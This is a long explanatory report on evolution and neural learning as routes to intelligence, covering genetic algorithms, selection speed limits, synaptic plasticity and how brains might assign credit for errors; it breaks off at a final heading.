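# Evolution and neural learning as routes to intelligence, and whether human thinking resembles a genetic algorithm

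## What are natural selection, genetic algorithms and neural learning?

Natural selection changes a population as some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. Learning changes a single brain through experience. Both produce things that work, such as an eye or the ability to ride a bicycle, without a designer specifying the result in advance. Computer scientists have imitated both since the 1950s. Genetic algorithms are computer searches that imitate natural selection, and artificial neural networks are programs that loosely imitate the brain. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks.

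### Natural selection

Some wolves have longer legs than others. They run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, and the cubs have long legs too. Over enough generations long legs spread through the population. The example is Darwin's own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes. In 1978 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the reasoning behind it to three conditions:

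- Individuals of a species differ from one another (variation).
- Offspring take after their parents, at least on average (heredity).
- Some variants leave more offspring than others (differing reproduction).

If wolves got long legs only by an accident of growth, the long-legged wolves would still run faster and leave more cubs, but their cubs would have ordinary legs and the population would stay as it was.

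The conditions don't cover every case. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that if two variants leave the same number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the faster breeder still takes over. The conditions are good enough for most purposes, though, and none of them requires genes. The biologist Richard Dawkins used the word "replicator" for anything that leaves copies of itself. In this report it means anything whose copies inherit its variations. Genes are the standard example, and Dawkins suggested that pieces of culture, which he called memes, might be another.

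The fitness of a variant is its expected number of offspring. Its selection coefficient, s, is its relative advantage, so a variant with s = 0.03 leaves on average 103 offspring for every 100 that its rivals leave. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. New variants come from mutation (changes in the DNA, often copying errors) and from recombination (the shuffling of two parents' genes in their offspring). This variation is blind, meaning that variants don't arise more often because they would be useful. Hunger, for example, doesn't make wolves more likely to get mutations for long legs.

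### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm is a computer search that keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones, and varies the copies by mutation and recombination. John Holland of the University of Michigan invented it in the 1960s. In *Genetic Algorithms* (1992), an article for general readers, Holland recalled that the first attempts to evolve programs had done poorly because they relied on mutation and left out mating. Also in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg was improving airfoils in Germany with mutation alone, starting from one parent and one altered offspring. Rechenberg's methods, called evolution strategies, are still used to train models by trying random changes to their parameters and moving toward the changes that score better.

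The textbook version of Holland's method, which Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996), sets out, runs as follows:

1. Make a population of random candidates, usually strings of 1s and 0s.
2. Score each candidate on the problem. In a genetic algorithm this score is the candidate's fitness.
3. Draw two parents at random, with better odds for better scores.
4. Cut both parents at the same random point and swap the ends, which gives two offspring. This is recombination, or "crossover". Some pairs skip it and yield plain copies.
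5. Flip each bit of the offspring with a small probability, typically one in a thousand. This is mutation.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are enough offspring to replace the old population, then go back to step 2.

Each pass through the loop is a generation, and a run usually lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. The programmer has to supply a way to write solutions as strings and a way to score them. Mitchell's earlier overview, *Genetic Algorithms* (1995), gives the example of a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so a whole route is a string of 200 bits. The score is higher the closer the robot ends up to the exit, so nobody has to know the route beforehand.

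### One generation, worked through

Mitchell also gives a toy problem small enough to follow by hand. The target is the string 11111111, and a candidate's score is its number of 1s. The four random candidates have a total score of 12, and in each draw, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by 12.

| Candidate | String | Score | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 17% |
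| B | 11101110 | 6 | 50% |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 8% |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 25% |

Say the draws produce the pairs B with D and B with C. A drops out, and C gets lucky. B and D swap everything after the first bit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. B and C skip crossover and yield copies of themselves. Then mutation flips the sixth bit of 10110100 and the first bit of the copy of B. (Two mutations in 32 bits is far more than a rate of one in a thousand would normally give. Mitchell puts them in to show the step.)

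| Offspring | String | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From B and D | 10110000 | 3 |
| From B and D | 01101110 | 5 |
| Copy of C | 00100000 | 1 |
| Copy of B, mutated | 01101110 | 5 |

The average score has risen from 3 to 3.5, but the best string, B, which scored 6, is gone. The procedure improves the population on average but doesn't protect any particular string. Half of the strings are now identical.

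A worse problem with the first table is that all four starting strings end in 0, so crossover can never produce one that ends in 1. Only a mutation in the last place can do that, and with four strings and a mutation rate of one in a thousand, the average wait is about 250 generations. This is why Holland described mutation as a kind of insurance. It seldom advances the search by itself, but it keeps the population from becoming too uniform to evolve further. A larger population also helps, because the chance that 50 random strings all end in 0 is negligible.

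### The same problem with a list of errors

A different kind of learner works on the problem with a single string, 00100000, and receives a list of the wrong positions after each attempt. The first list is 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The learner flips those seven bits and reaches the answer, 11111111, after one correction.

The genetic algorithm gets much less information. For the same string, its score is 1 out of 8, which shows that one bit is right but not which one. A careful searcher can find out by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. Seven trials are enough to work out all eight bits, because the total score then determines the last one. For a string of 1,000 bits, this method takes 999 trials, while the learner with the list still needs only one correction. The advantage of a detailed error over a single score therefore grows with the length of the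 string.

The learner with the list isn't necessarily cleverer, because somebody had to supply the list, and for many problems nobody can. If the robot stops twelve steps short of the exit, that result alone doesn't show which of its 100 moves was the mistake. Credit assignment means working out which of a system's many parts caused a success or an error, and so which to change. When a wolf starves, its death is a single result for thousands of genes, and we can't tell from it which were good or bad.

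The toy problem is also easier than most real ones, because each bit affects the score separately. Holland stressed that in harder problems two bits may help together although each does harm alone, so testing them one by one is misleading. Holland's answer was crossover, which passes on short runs of bits as blocks and tries them in new combinations. Any search that has only a score to go on faces mathematical limits, but it can still be useful, and it may be the only option when no other information is available.

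### Brains and neural networks

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a study of four brains. Adding the only comparable study, which covered five more brains, gave a range of estimates from 61 to 99 billion. Neurons meet at synapses, junctions where one cell typically releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. The strength of a synapse changes with activity. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in the 1940s that brains learn by strengthening the connections between neurons that are repeatedly active together. On this account, a pianist who learns a new piece keeps much the same neurons as before, but the strength of the connections between them changes.

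Most neuroscientists accept some version of this. Panuccio, Petrosini and Berretta (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity and the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory*, describe changes in synaptic strength as widely recognised to be the main cellular basis of learning and memory. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, agree that strong evidence ties such changes to learned behaviour, but consider it unproven that brains store memories only in synapses. Researchers have restored a fear memory in rodents after chemically reversing the synaptic strengthening that came with learning it. Brains may store some information inside cells, or in the pattern of which neurons connect to which. "Change in the strength of connections" is therefore a good but probably incomplete working description of learning in a brain.

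Artificial neural networks borrow the brain's basic layout, with nodes that hold numbers in place of neurons and connections of adjustable strength in place of synapses. Erden (2025) calls the analogy with real neurons questionable in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*. According to the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the physicist John Hopfield worked in 1982 with a network of 30 nodes and 435 connections, whereas large language models can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

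A program sets those adjustable numbers, usually by gradient descent, which means changing them all a little in the direction that most reduces the system's error. For example, a single connection with strength 1 and input 2 gives an output of 1 × 2 = 2. If the right answer is 6, the output is off by 4, and the squared error, which is the usual measure, is 16. Calculus shows that a tiny increase in the strength lowers the squared error by 16 times the size of that increase, so the slope is 16 downward. If the program raises the strength by a tenth of the slope, from 1 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64. Another step takes the strength to 2.92 and the output to 5.84, and further steps bring the strength closer to 3, which gives the right answer.

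If we add a second connection whose input happened to be 0, it contributes nothing to the output, so its slope is 0 and the program doesn't change it. This is a simple example of credit assignment. In a network with a trillion connections, each has its own slope, and together the slopes serve the same purpose as the list of wrong bits in the toy problem. The slopes are accurate only near the current connection strengths, so the steps have to be small. Hebb's rule, by contrast, depends on which neurons fire together and doesn't use a measured error. Researchers dispute whether brains do anything like gradient descent.

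### Genes, brains and culture

Three kinds of change are easy to confuse because each can leave people able to do what their ancestors could not. Genes change over generations. A brain changes over a lifetime, which is called "within-lifetime learning". Culture changes across lifetimes as people teach and imitate one another, and it can change while genes stay the same.

Nobody is born able to read. Learning to read changes the connections in a child's brain, and those changes are lost when that person dies. But writing has lasted for about five thousand years because readers taught other readers, and people added alphabets, punctuation and printing along the way. Knowledge and skills that people pass on in this way and improve over generations are called cumulative culture. Through their genes, children inherit eyes, hands and a brain capable of learning a script, whether or not they grow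 up with books.

Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, note that there is apparently no biological mechanism for offspring to inherit behaviour that a parent learned. Research on epigenetics, the inheritance of traits without a change in the DNA sequence, has reopened the wider question of whether acquired traits can pass to offspring. Thomsen and Rasmussen also note that human evolution takes thousands of years, while culture, especially technology, can change in decades or less.

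### Which is more powerful, and are they the same thing?

One question is whether natural selection or learning is the more powerful route to intelligence. Natural selection built the brain, so everything people learn depends on it. But it worked slowly: Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, date the first life to 3.5 billion years ago and the human genus to 3 million years ago. A child learns to read in a few years, but with a brain that already existed. The answer depends on whether "powerful" means fast, efficient, or able to find things the other process can't.

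The other question is whether learning is itself a form of natural selection. Erden and Faltings describe one way in which it might be. A neural network starts with random connection strengths, and gradient descent builds up the patterns that reduce the error and shrinks the rest, much as selection would. They add that this happens only once, with no fresh variation on top of what survives. The process also copies nothing, so it is at most selectionist, meaning that it only strengthens or weakens items in an existing stock. Some philosophers go much further, holding that all knowledge grows by guessing and discarding the bad guesses. The learner with the list is evidence against this view, because it flips exactly the seven wrong bits, which blind variation could do only by luck.

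## How fast can natural selection build something new?

A useful new variant has to appear, survive its first few generations and then spread through the population. Biologists have long had formulas for how likely this is and how long it takes. In the blog post *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used them to argue that natural selection is a slow and inefficient designer. Yudkowsky is a writer on AI rather than a biologist, but the formulas are standard. The post's references are a textbook on molecular evolution and a 1927 paper by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane.

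### A single new variant

A new variant starts with one carrier, who may die young or stay childless for unrelated reasons. Haldane found that a variant with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of reaching fixation, which means spreading to the whole population. If carriers have 3% more offspring than their rivals, which is a lot for a mutation, the variant has about a 6% chance of fixation and otherwise disappears.

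To derive the formula, let x be the chance that a single copy leaves a lasting line of descendants. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out. If the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + s, this gives 1 − x = e^(−(1 + s)x). For small s, that reduces to sx = x²/2, so x = 2s.

A variant that does spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach fixation, where N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s. The ratio must go from about 1 to N to about N to 1, which is growth by a factor of N². That takes about ln(N²)/s = 2 ln(N)/s generations. The cases below are Yudkowsky's, with a column added for a species with 25-year generations, roughly the human figure.

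| Advantage (s) | Population (N) | Generations to fixation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100,000 | 768 | 19,200 |
| 0.03 | 500,000 | 875 | 21,900 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 2,763 | 69,100 |

All three periods are longer than people have farmed. Population size makes little difference, since a population five times as large adds only 107 generations. The strength of selection and the length of a generation matter much more. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes goes through 768 generations in 11 days.

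The table leaves out the wait for the variant to appear. Copying errors change a given base, or letter, of DNA about once in 100 million copies, so a particular mutation appears about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations, and the spread takes another 921. Doubling the population halves the wait for a successful mutation, which is one reason bacteria adapt so quickly.

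### Parts that depend on one another

Suppose that variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also carry variant A. While 1% of the population has A, B helps only one in a hundred of its carriers, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, B's chance of fixation is 10%. B therefore usually can't spread until A is common, and a third variant that is useful only with B usually can't spread until B is common. Yudkowsky concluded that, at roughly a thousand generations per variant, a complex adaptation can take millions of years.

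The waiting isn't quite that strict, because B already has a 5% chance when A has reached half the population. Variants that don't depend on one another can also spread at the same time. But dependence can stop evolution altogether, as well as slow it down. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, compare the two extremes of a standard model in which a population starts from a random genome and improves by one mutation at a time. If no position in the genome affects any other, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three quarters of the positions. If every position affects every other, the population stops improving after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, where L is the number of positions. For a bacterium with 5 million positions, that is about 17 improvements. Every possible single change then makes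 things worse, although almost the whole genome is still random.

Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes. Interactions between genes are everywhere, but most genes don't interact with all the others.

One animal species also can't usually acquire another's adaptations. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes and lions don't get it, because genes pass from parents to offspring and these species don't interbreed. Bacteria and archaea, however, often adapt to new environments and to antibiotics by taking in genes from other lineages, as Barton notes.

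### How many bits per generation?

In 1957 Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one variant with another. Stronger selection kills more carriers of the old variant in each generation but completes the replacement sooner, and the two effects cancel. In the simplest case, the total number of deaths is ln(1/p) times the population size, where p is the new variant's starting share of the population. For a variant that starts at 1 in 100,000, this is 11.5 times the population. Haldane allowed for complications such as paired genes and put the usual total at about 30 times the population. If selection for one variant removes a tenth of each generation, the replacement takes 300 generations.

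Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* objects that the limit depends on the kind of selection. Under hard selection, individuals die because their genes fall short of a fixed standard, and these deaths add to those from other causes. Under soft selection, individuals compete for a limited number of places. If a wood has room for 100 nests and 300 birds want one, 200 will go without in any case, and selection only affects which ones. A species can therefore replace many variants at once under soft selection without extra deaths.

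Haldane's cost of fixing a variant equals the information gained by fixing it, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains. The geneticist Motoo Kimura noticed this. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he used a standard cost of 0.199 per generation, or about 0.29 bits, where one bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities. At that rate, animals have accumulated on the order of 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

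Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995. If a pair has n offspring and two of them survive to breed, selection can add at most log₂(n/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. The limit applies to the whole species, not to each family. Worden counts only information that shows in the body or behaviour. For example, a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed gains one bit.

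The actual rate can be much lower than the limit. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. All 40 bits will practically never come together by chance, so the organ has to evolve in steps, say ten steps of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One individual in 16 has the first 4 bits right by luck, and these individuals' descendants need about 130 generations to become half of the population. Ten such steps take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden concludes from the limit that the human brain can have at most a few percent more design information than the brains of other primates, because it has had only about 2 million years to diverge.

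### A correction, and the case for sex

Yudkowsky also used the one-bit limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, posted the day after the first piece, to estimate how much working DNA a mammal can have. Yudkowsky argued that every harmful mutation must eventually cause one death, or harmful mutations would pile up. With one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 100 million bases, selection could therefore keep at most about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes, in working order.

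Yudkowsky later added a correction to the post, after a simulation written to check the argument did not produce the expected limit. Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information a population can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. For mammals that would allow 10¹⁶ bases, far more than the 3 billion in the human genome. Yudkowsky advised readers not to cite the calculation, but still thought that species gain roughly a bit per generation, because this fits the observed pace of evolution. The correction doesn't affect the formulas for a single variant, which come from the earlier post.

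The mistake was to assume that each death removes only one harmful mutation. When individuals compete, the losers tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, so a single death can remove several. The physicist David MacKay had used the same idea in 1999 to argue that sex makes evolution much faster.

In MacKay's model, fitness is the number of good positions in the genome, as in the toy problem with the string of 1s. If genomes have 10,000 positions set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If the less fit half dies, the survivors average about 5,040. Mating then shuffles their genes, so the offspring also average about 5,040 and vary almost as much as before, and the next round adds about 40 more. Without mating, copies of the best genomes take over, the variation runs out, and the population has to wait for new mutations. The gain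 from sex grows with the square root of the genome's length. For 100 million positions, it is about 4,000 good positions per generation, compared with roughly one from mutation alone.

Worden calls the model absurd because it assumes that the effects of genes add up. Cells depend on chains of chemical reactions, and if one enzyme in a chain doesn't work, the others are useless. Fitness is then more like a product than a sum, and a single zero makes the product zero. Worden also objects that nobody can look at a genome and count its "good" positions, so MacKay's bits don't measure anything a biologist could observe.

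Multiplying fitness effects isn't enough to make the old limit hold, although the objection about zeros is a good one. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated a population of only 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, in which each good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01. Selection kept 88 bits of information in the population. That corresponds to about 670 good variants per individual, which a random genome would practically never have, since chance alone would give 500.

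Hledík and colleagues also proved a general limit, which is higher than the early ones by a factor of the population size. Evolution can get near it only if selection on each gene is weak. Even without selection, a variant sometimes reaches fixation by chance, and a little selection is enough to shift the odds. When selection is strong, most of it goes into making the variant spread faster, which adds little information about where evolution ends up. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their calculations, so they arrived at the strict limit that holds for strong selection.

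For humans, the new limit would allow about 600 bits per generation under favourable assumptions, enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. Worden may still be right that the human brain contains little new design, but one bit per generation is not a law of nature, so that limit doesn't prove his claim.

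### Selection on many existing variants

The calculation with a single mutation leaves out most of what selection has to work with. Populations already contain a great many variants, and selection can act on all of them at once. Breeders of plants and animals have a formula for this, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the parents' average differs from the average of their whole generation. R, the response, is how far the offspring's average moves. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up.

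Suppose that leg length in wolves has a heritability of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. If the wolves that breed have legs 0.3 centimetres longer than average, the selection differential is 0.1 standard deviations. Their cubs' legs will then be 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.09 centimetres, longer than the previous generation's average. At this rate, average leg length increases by one standard deviation in about 33 generations. A single new variant with a selective advantage of s = 0.03 takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000 wolves.

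The trait can change this fast because each variant only has to become slightly more common. If 1,000 variants have equal effects on leg length and each starts at a frequency of 50%, they only have to rise to about 52% to lengthen the average leg by a standard deviation. Almost all the variation remains, so the process can continue. Barton (2016) relates this to the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness that comes from additive genetic effects. Sex helps supply that variation by making new combinations of variants.

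This is the best reply to Yudkowsky's picture of evolution, and I think it succeeds for traits like size, speed or the timing of growth. It doesn't work for everything, because selection can lengthen a leg much faster than it can produce a new one. The equation applies only when the trait varies, and if every wolf has four legs, selection among them won't produce a fifth. It also requires effects that roughly add up, and the parts of a new mechanism often have no useful effect until other parts are in place.

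### Can evolution get better at evolving?

Both the formulas and the breeder's equation take the supply of variants as given. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolution can use past experience to improve that supply. Mutations would still be random, but the same mutation can have very different effects depending on how an animal develops.

The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives limbs as an example. If each limb grows independently, a taller animal needs a separate mutation for each one, and an animal with one long leg may be worse off than before. If the same genes control all four limbs, a single mutation can lengthen them together. Selection can favour this shared control by acting on how genes switch one another on and off. After many generations of selection for matching limbs, most new variants may also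 have matching limbs, including at sizes that no ancestor had. The 2017 paper *How evolution learns to generalise* describes this as a way for past selection to make promising variants more common and useless ones rarer.

Watson and Szathmáry's idea requires only that new problems resemble old ones. It doesn't need foresight, so it addresses the common objection that natural selection can't prepare for needs that don't exist yet. *Wanted*, a 2026 paper on how organisms regulate random variation, answers the same objection by arguing that selection can favour more variation when the useful variants outweigh the harmful ones that come with them, and otherwise favours less.

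*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues, who forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA in a regulatory gene, where mutations then became very common. These mutations worked as a switch that let the bacteria adapt each time. The result shows that selection can improve the supply of variants, but it did so in only one lineage and for two recurring conditions, which is much less than inventing something new.

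*The variability of evolvability* found large differences in whether simulated populations became better at adapting. Changing conditions alone didn't predict the outcome, because it also depended on which combinations of traits were fit. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) proposes that networks of genes or species can adapt without any selection if their connections give way slightly under stress. In theory, such networks can store patterns and solve difficult problems, but how much this process has contributed to real evolution is unknown.

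A much better supply of variants would shorten the wait for a useful one, but would barely change how long it takes to spread. In the population of a million, a successful mutation with a 3% advantage took about 1,700 generations to appear and 921 to spread. If that spot in the DNA mutated a thousand times as often, the wait would fall to less than two generations. The spread would still take about 900, because each carrier can pass the variant only to its own offspring.

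## How does a brain learn within one lifetime, and how fast?

A useful mutation needs hundreds of generations to spread through a population, but a strengthened synapse increases the effect of the next signal that crosses it. Neuroscientists know several ways in which synapses change, but they know much less about how a brain finds which of its about 100 trillion synapses to change.

### Neurons that are active together

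In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo gave Hebb's idea its first strong experimental support. They sent rapid bursts of electrical pulses along nerve fibres in the hippocampus of rabbits, a region that brains need for forming new memories. For hours afterwards, the same fibres had a stronger effect on the neurons they connect to. The best-studied form of this strengthening works as follows:

1. The sending neuron fires and releases glutamate, a chemical that crosses the synapse and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron.
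2. One kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, has a magnesium ion stuck in it like a plug. The plug comes out only if the receiving neuron is already active.
3. With the plug out, calcium flows into the receiving neuron.
4. A large rise in calcium sets off reactions that add receptors of another kind to the synapse, so the next release of glutamate has a larger effect. A smaller rise tends to remove receptors, which weakens the synapse.

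The order of firing also matters. *Is Learning in Biological Neural Networks based on Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Christensen and Kallsen, 2024) describes a connection as strengthening when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakening when it fires just after. The change is larger when the two fire closer together, and they usually have to fire within some tens of milliseconds of each other.

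As a simplified example, suppose one neuron responds to the sight of a lemon and another makes the mouth water. At first, only the sour taste activates the second neuron. If the sight regularly comes just before the taste, the connection between the two neurons strengthens until the sight alone makes the mouth water. But Hebb's rule doesn't depend on results, so a pianist who plays the same wrong note every day reinforces the mistake.

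### Better or worse than expected

Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release across large parts of the brain, carries information about results. In the 1990s the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice. Unexpected juice produced a burst of firing. When a light regularly came before the juice, the neurons began to fire in a burst at the light and stopped responding to the juice. If the light came on but the juice didn't follow, the neurons fell silent when it was due.

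Dopamine neurons therefore seem to report the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which researchers call the reward prediction error. In the simplest model, the expectation V changes after each trial by a fraction α of the error:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward. Say the juice is worth 1, V starts at 0 and α is 0.2. The first error is 1, which raises V to 0.2. The second is 0.8, which raises V to 0.36. After ten trials V is 0.89, so the juice causes an error of 0.11. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −0.89, which corresponds to the silence in Schultz's recordings. A fuller model, temporal-difference learning, also counts a sudden change in expectation as an error. The light raises the expectation from 0 to 0.89 before any juice arrives, so the burst moves to the light.

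In 2014, Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine also enlarged synapses in slices of mouse brain if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the synapses were active. A brain can use this to reinforce whatever it was doing just before things went well. Dopamine also helps start movements, among other things, and researchers still argue about how much of its activity the prediction error explains.

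### Learning from a single experience

People can remember an event that happened only once, and the hippocampus has a form of plasticity fast enough to help explain this. Some neurons there are place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues triggered strong, prolonged bursts of activity in single hippocampal neurons while mice ran on a treadmill. Often, after just one burst, the neuron fired the next time the mouse reached the part of the track where the burst had occurred, as a place cell would.

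The burst strengthens synapses that were active within a few seconds of it, before or after. A mouse can run the length of a room in that time, so the strengthened synapses can include ones that were active along a whole stretch of track. Hebbian plasticity couldn't do this, because it works over milliseconds and needs many repetitions. Bursts also occur without an experimenter inducing them, and signals from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex help to trigger them.

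In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues proposed an explanation for why people have to practise even though one trial can be enough to learn something. A network that makes large changes for each new example tends to overwrite what it learned from earlier ones. They suggested that the hippocampus stores single events quickly, while the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, changes slowly and picks up what many events have in common.

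### Which synapse was to blame?

When a tennis player's serve lands a metre too long, dopamine can signal that the result was worse than expected, but the signal is the same for all of the millions of neurons that took part. This is the same credit assignment problem as with the robot that stopped short of the exit. In MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026), the neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls learning from such a shared signal workable but inefficient.

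Working out how to change a connection is hard even in a chain of two. Suppose the input is 1 and the output is the input times the strengths of both connections. The first has strength 1. If the second has strength 2, the output is 2. If the output should have been 1, the first connection has to weaken to 0.5. Now suppose the second connection has strength −2, meaning that it inhibits the next neuron. The output is −2, and if it should have been −3, it is again too high by 1. But this time the first connection has to strengthen to 1.5. The same error can therefore require opposite changes to the first connection, depending on the strength of the second.

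Artificial networks solve this with backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the slopes for gradient descent. The program starts from the error at the output and works backwards, multiplying by the strength of each connection on the way. A computer can look up those strengths, but no known mechanism gives a synapse this information about other synapses further along. In the 1980s, Francis Crick and others called backpropagation unrealistic as a theory of the brain.

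### Two ways a brain might solve it

Brains may approximate backpropagation. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that an artificial network can learn even if the error travels back through fixed, random connections. The forward connections gradually come to roughly align with the random ones, which makes the feedback useful. In a 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed that feedback connections push earlier neurons toward the activity that would have produced a better output. The difference between a neuron's activity with and without this push would then be an error signal that the neuron's synapses could use without information from elsewhere.

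Pyramidal neurons in the cortex might suit this purpose. They receive signals from the senses and earlier areas mostly near the cell body, and feedback from higher areas mostly at the far ends of a long dendrite, a branch that collects incoming signals. A neuron could in principle process ordinary signals near the body and corrections at the far end. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) develops a theory of this kind, in which feedback to the dendrites triggers bursts of firing and the bursts change the synapses. Simulated networks using this mechanism learned to recognise images and to perform tasks for reward.

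The other possibility needs no tailored feedback. In 2023 the statistician Johannes Schmidt-Hieber described a model in which the random timing of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, nudges every connection a little up or down. The brain then compares the new error with the previous one. For small nudges, the rule for each connection is roughly

change = −2α × (change in error) × (nudge)

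where α sets the size of the steps. Suppose that α is 0.5, a connection gets a nudge of +0.1 and the error falls by 1. The connection then becomes stronger by 0.1. Had the error risen by 1, it would have become weaker by 0.1. All connections use the same change in error, so dopamine or a similar signal could supply it.

Under this rule, a connection also gets credit for improvements that other connections caused. These mistakes cancel out over many trials, and Schmidt-Hieber proved that on average the rule follows a slightly blurred version of gradient descent. But a single update is mostly noise, and he admitted that the method seemed too slow to explain how well brains learn.

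In Schmidt-Hieber's model, each example leads to one update per connection. Christensen and Kallsen instead let each example lead to many small updates, reasoning that neurons fire many times while an animal deals with a single event. With enough updates, the connections follow gradient descent almost exactly, although nothing in the brain calculates a gradient. Christensen and Kallsen also proved that the typical deviation from gradient descent is at most a constant times √(d/n), where d is the number of connections and n the number of updates per example. A network with a thousand times as many connections therefore needs a thousand times as many updates per example to keep the same guarantee, which would be hard to achieve in a whole brain.

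### Looking for error signals in single neurons

Neurons that help and neurons that hinder should receive different feedback if it is tailored to each neuron, but the same feedback if all neurons get the same signal. Testing this is difficult because nobody knows what a given neuron contributes to a serve or a piano piece.

In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by deciding each neuron's contribution themselves. They picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons in each mouse's cortex and randomly divided them into two groups. A computer read the neurons' activity through a microscope and used it to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the first group turned the pattern toward the horizontal, and activity in the second turned it back. If the mouse got the pattern to the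 horizontal within 28 seconds, it received sugar water. The researchers set the target so that untrained activity would reach it about half the time.

All six mice improved over two weeks, mainly by quieting the second group. The researchers compared activity near each neuron's cell body with activity far out on its dendrite. The two were nearly always active together, but sometimes the dendrite's response was larger or smaller than expected from the response near the cell body. Dendrites in the first group were relatively more active while the pattern was getting closer to the target, and those in the second group while it was getting further away. Every mouse showed this reversal, which a single signal to all neurons wouldn't produce.

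The dendrites also held a little information about success. Using only the differences, a computer could distinguish successful from failed trials with 57% accuracy in the two seconds before the outcome and 63% in the two seconds after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

In other mice, the researchers used light to switch on cells that inhibit the far dendrites. The tailored signals disappeared and the mice learned poorly. This supports the idea that learning needs the signals, but the light also made the neurons less active overall, which may have disrupted learning in other ways. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the signals instruct synapses to change or just help control the neuron from moment to moment. The signals also differed from those in standard backpropagation because they tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was.

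In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained 22 mice to lick a spout on the left or the right, depending on a sound. They then moved both spouts to the right, so that the left spout blocked the tongue's old path to the right one. Movement errors typically rose from 6% to 42% of the trials that called for a lick to the right. The mice corrected only some of these errors, so the researchers could separate activity related to the error from activity related to the correction. The extra activity in the dendrites came with the corrections. A signal that follows a mistake may therefore help correct the current movement rather than improve the next one.

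The two studies looked at different parts of the cortex. Scheib and colleagues also recorded dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days so, unlike Francioni and colleagues, they couldn't compare the two within a single event. Neither study shows a tailored signal changing a particular synapse. Researchers also don't know where the signals come from, or whether they pass back through several brain areas as errors pass back through the layers of a network in backpropagation. Different regions may well learn by different rules, as the one-trial plasticity of the hippocampus suggests.

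### Ten bits per second

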